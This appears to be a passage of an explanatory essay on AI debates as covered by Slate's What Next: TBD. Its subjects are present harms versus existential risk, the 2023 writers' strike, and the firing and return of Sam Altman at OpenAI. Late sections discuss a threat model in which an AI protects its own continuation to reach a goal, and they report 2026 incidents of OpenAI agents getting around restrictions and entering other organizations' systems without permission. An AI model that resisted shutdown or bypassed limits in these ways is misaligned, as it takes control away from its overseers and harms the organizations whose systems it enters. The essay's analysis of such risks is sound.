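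One former AdVon writer, a contractor speaking anonymously, described starting out at a few cents a word and then editing AI drafts for even less. The contractor also wrote detailed notes on the software's mistakes, and said AdVon ended the work once the program needed little help. This is one person's account, but it describes AI replacing a worker more directly than anything that happened at Reviewed.

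Surveys from 2026 show that AI use at work was widespread but often occasional. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 53 percent of US employees said they used it at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. According to the Census Bureau, about a quarter of US businesses used AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. These surveys measure use, so they can't show how many people have lost their jobs, and they provide little evidence of whether companies profited from the rush of January 2023. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. In September 2025, What Next: TBD had invited the technology critic Ed Zitron to discuss an industry that, in Slate's summary, could do everything "except feasibly turn a profit".

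## Present harms, existential risk and control of OpenAI

Slate released "Who's Afraid of A.I.?" on 12 May 2023, less than two weeks after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced he had left Google. Hinton had helped develop neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In a clip played in WNYC Studios' *REGULATE ME*, he said he wanted to "blow the whistle" about AI systems taking control from people. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Elon Musk has funded, had published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but no major company paused.

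Both warnings were about existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The guest, Meredith Whittaker, wanted to talk about present harms, the damage that AI systems already do through surveillance, biased decisions and worse working conditions.

### Whittaker's argument

In the extracts that Belshaw reprinted, Whittaker first argues that companies train their systems on data "gathered through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business model". This description fits ad-selection software better than ChatGPT. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mainly on web pages, books and Wikipedia without asking the writers, but copying a published page is not surveillance in the usual sense.

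She also says that a handful of corporations control the data and the computers, with "almost no accountability". This was a strong point in 2023, since even OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run capable models that companies have released for free, but very few organizations can afford to train one.

Whittaker then lists people these systems already put at risk, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. In *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, published the same month, Fast Company asked her about Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker answered that such harms are existential for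 the people who suffer them, and that Hinton was worried about men like himself losing power.

Whittaker concludes that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" means treating everyone else's suffering as unimportant until then. But extinction would kill low-wage workers too, and a person can fear it simply because so many would die. Hinton also wasn't asking anyone to wait before dealing with other harms. Whittaker is more convincing about whose warnings get attention. Gebru raised her concerns years earlier and lost her job, while Hinton's made international news within days. That is a fair criticism of Google and the press, but it has no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

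On existential risk, Whittaker told Fast Company that she saw no evidence of "the spark of consciousness" in large models, and that people could still unplug the servers. But a program could be dangerous without being conscious if it pursued a goal effectively. Unplugging is a better objection, though it gets harder as more hospitals, banks and governments depend on the same data centers.

### The writers' strike

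According to Slate, the fight over AI was "happening right now" in the strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers. The strike had begun on 2 May, and the show had already covered it in the episode *What the Writers' Strike Is Really About*, with the television writer Michelle Dean and the Los Angeles Times reporter Anousha Sakoui. The notes for that episode mention streaming pay before they mention AI, which reasonably reflects the union's priorities.

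Fortune (2023) reported that writers feared a studio would generate a rough script from a few prompts and then hire someone at a lower rate to improve it. The former AdVon contractor described a similar arrangement for product reviews. This can work even if the software writes badly. The screenwriter Danny Strong called ChatGPT "a terrible writer" but still found AI terrifying. Disconnect (2023), introducing an interview with John Lopez of the guild's AI working group, also attributed the danger to what studios could do with the tools rather than to how well the tools wrote.

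The strike ended on 27 September after 148 days, and 99 percent of voting members approved the new contract. It included these rules on AI:

- AI-generated text does not count as source material, so a studio can't use a machine's draft to reduce a writer's credit.
- Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.
- A company must tell writers when material it gives them contains AI-generated text.

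The guild did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts. It only reserved the right to object.

The contract supports Whittaker's view that workers can limit how companies use AI if they withhold their labor together. But the guild had more than 11,000 members and could stop much of Hollywood's production. Most of the people on Whittaker's list have no comparable union, so the strike is weak evidence that they could do the same.

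### Does one risk distract from the other?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement that called preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority" and grouped the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was only 22 words long because the signers disagreed about what the threat looked like and how to stop it.

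People who worry about extinction have mostly not dismissed nearer harms. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before machines that might replace humanity. Hinton, despite his remark about Gebru, told The New Yorker that "a whole bunch of risks" concerned him and called himself a latecomer to them. In his 2024 Nobel Prize speech, he first said that surveillance and online crime needed urgent attention, then turned to what he called a longer-term existential threat. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that fear of AI doom mostly takes existing worries "one step further", so the two camps should work together.

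Critics reply that attention is limited. Gebru and three co-authors, quoted on Slashdot, called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accused AI companies of using talk of existential risk to misdirect regulators. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) point out that a "global priority" should be among the most important and urgent problems, so the statement does imply a ranking.

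Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this dispute in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but the experiments didn't test whether warnings of catastrophe affect how governments divide their money and meeting time.

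Governments varied in how much attention they gave to present harms. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, the subject of Slate's episode with Cecilia Kang that week, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and also told agencies to address discrimination by algorithms. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI summit, which began two days after the order, concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 organizations complained in an open letter that it had sidelined workers and the communities most affected. The two-day summit may have been too short to cover both subjects.

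The host of Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast* offers a useful counterargument, seeing no reason to postpone discussing existential threats until governments have dealt with copyright, privacy and fraud. Even if it is wrong to make today's victims wait, it is hard to see why a possible catastrophe should be ignored until they have been helped.

### The firing of Sam Altman

By November 2023, the argument about risk had become entangled in a fight over who controlled OpenAI. Slate's episode with Mike Isaac came out on 21 November, hours before OpenAI announced that Altman would return. O'Leary's interview with Karen Hao, "A Moral War for A.I.", followed on 1 December.

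OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing. The subsidiary limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

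OpenAI's profit-making side employed nearly all the staff and sold the products, though O'Leary's narration describes it as only a small part of the company. The structure limited investors' returns but did little to limit the size of the business.

On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman came back under a new board of three men: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo had been on the original board and had voted to fire Altman, although O'Leary says "the original board is gone".

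Hao thought the board "kind of did its job". The directors could dismiss a chief executive who they believed was leading the company away from its mission, and Altman had helped write the rules that gave them this power. She accepted criticism of how they dismissed him, but not of the decision itself.

O'Leary said in her narration that self-regulation in the AI business now seemed "almost painfully naive", given the money involved. Hao agreed later in the episode. She called the structure an experiment in the best possible form of self-regulation and said "it still fell apart".

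The view that the board did its job is compatible with the view that self-regulation failed. The directors could legally fire Altman but couldn't make anyone stay. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have valued the company at about $86 billion. A better-prepared board might have done better. The directors never told the staff their reasons, which made it easier for employees to side with Altman. The episode shows that legal authority is not enough when the staff and the main investor can leave together, but one failure, partly due to poor execution, can't prove that every such arrangement will fail.

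### O'Leary's questions about power and secrecy

O'Leary asked whether Altman now had more power. "I would guess yes," Hao said, though she thought that would depend on whether the new directors became his allies. She counted his loss of a board seat as a real concession. He got the seat back in March 2024, less than four months after losing it, so her guess was right.

Hao expected that the reasons for the firing would have to come from the directors who had made the decision, because employees didn't know them. She and Charlie Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees for The Atlantic, as Tech Policy Press notes, and the reasons were still unclear.

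In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former director, said that Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her off the board after she published a research paper, according to Fortune (2024). She and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified about his truthfulness in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Ilya Sutskever, also a former director, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer but not a director, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

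Sutskever and Murati have both founded competing companies, so their accounts call for some caution, but they broadly agree with Toner's. The New Yorker reporter Andrew Marantz said in Offline's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* that "it wasn't one thing" but an accumulation of small details. This would help explain why the board struggled to give a convincing reason in November 2023. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale might have settled more, but Marantz's co-author Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the firm's findings were not put in writing. OpenAI published only a summary of about 800 words, in which it blamed a breakdown in trust and said Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

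O'Leary also asked Hao whether the all-male board worried her. Hao said the board would worry her "whether or not they're all men", because three people can't represent society. She thought one woman or one non-white director might have created a false sense of representation. OpenAI added three women to the board in March 2024, but the board still chose its own members, so Hao's larger objection remained.

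Asked how anyone could know where AI affects their life, Hao said, "We don't." She then qualified this, saying that people know AI has a large effect but often don't know whose AI a doctor, teacher or lawyer is using. They therefore can't judge how far to trust a result or whom to challenge when it is wrong, and regulators can't write suitable rules. Stanford's transparency index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, suggests that the problem has continued. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though Stanford had also changed the questions.

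O'Leary asked what listeners who found all this too complicated should be thinking about. Hao suggested asking schools which AI products they use and how, and asking local governments which agencies plan to buy AI and who will be accountable for it. She also told consumers to choose companies whose conduct they approve of. These are sensible questions, but Hao's advice depends on disclosure that she had just said was missing. A teacher, for example, may not know which company's model the school's software uses.

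### What the risks look like

In her narration, O'Leary divides the field into "techno optimists" and "AI doomers". Hao adds a third group, people concerned with present harms. Schneier, in *AI Risks*, also identifies people who care mainly about revenue or national security, so it is too simple to describe the dispute as a moral war between two sides.

When O'Leary asked about existential and day-to-day risks, Hao first described a program that learns far faster than people and can instantly pass on what it learns. Such a program might become better than humans at many tasks, manipulate people, and destroy them if they got in the way of its "objective function", which she said was to perpetuate its own existence.

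That last part makes the fear too easy to dismiss. The usual argument doesn't need a program whose purpose is survival. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the program keeps running and nobody interferes, so a program given an ordinary task can end up protecting itself. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* gives the example of an AI that shuts down phone networks to stop other people from booking a table at a restaurant. Altman once wrote that a superhuman machine might not care about people and, "in an effort to accomplish some other goal, wipes us out".

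The Scientific American essay calls such scenarios science fiction, because AI couldn't plan the necessary steps and had no independent access to critical systems. Hao similarly doubted whether software without a body could act in the physical world. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents got around restrictions or entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, so the lack of a body now looks like much weaker protection. The incidents don't show that extinction is likely, because extinction would also require systems that people couldn't stop.

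Hao's examples of day-to-day risks had already happened: self-driving cars that killed pedestrians, facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests of Black men, and hiring software that rejected women. The evidence for these is much more direct. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match and held him for about 30 hours. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned from past applications, mostly from men, to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". But none of Hao's examples involves generative AI. They show that institutions use faulty software, but are weaker evidence about ChatGPT in particular.

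Hao also explained why the camps disagree about method. People who fear extinction say any look into the future has to be hypothetical. The other camp says fixing today's systems is the best way to get safer ones later. That seems right for some problems, such as companies hiding errors or ignoring warnings from staff. It is less clear that making a hiring tool fairer would help control a much more capable system.

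### OpenAI's structure after 2023

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the arrangement that Hao described. It turned its for-profit side into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares. According to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), the foundation also has a special class of share that lets it control the company's board even if it sells that stake.

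On paper, the nonprofit still has the power it used in 2023, but critics doubt that it would use that power again. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026), only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline OpenAI had agreed with California. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.02 percent of the holdings, though the restructuring was only two months old and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash.

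In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so it never decided whether the company had abandoned its mission, the Miami Herald reported. The following month OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Going public would bring in more investors interested in profit, but it would also legally require OpenAI to disclose more information.

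Hao had hoped that policymakers would learn from the board's failure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did step in. They attached conditions to the restructuring, so OpenAI no longer regulates itself entirely. In the 2024 What Next: TBD episode *Who's Going to Regulate AI?*, Rachael Myrow of the San Francisco broadcaster KQED discussed a California safety bill that AI companies and Nancy Pelosi opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.
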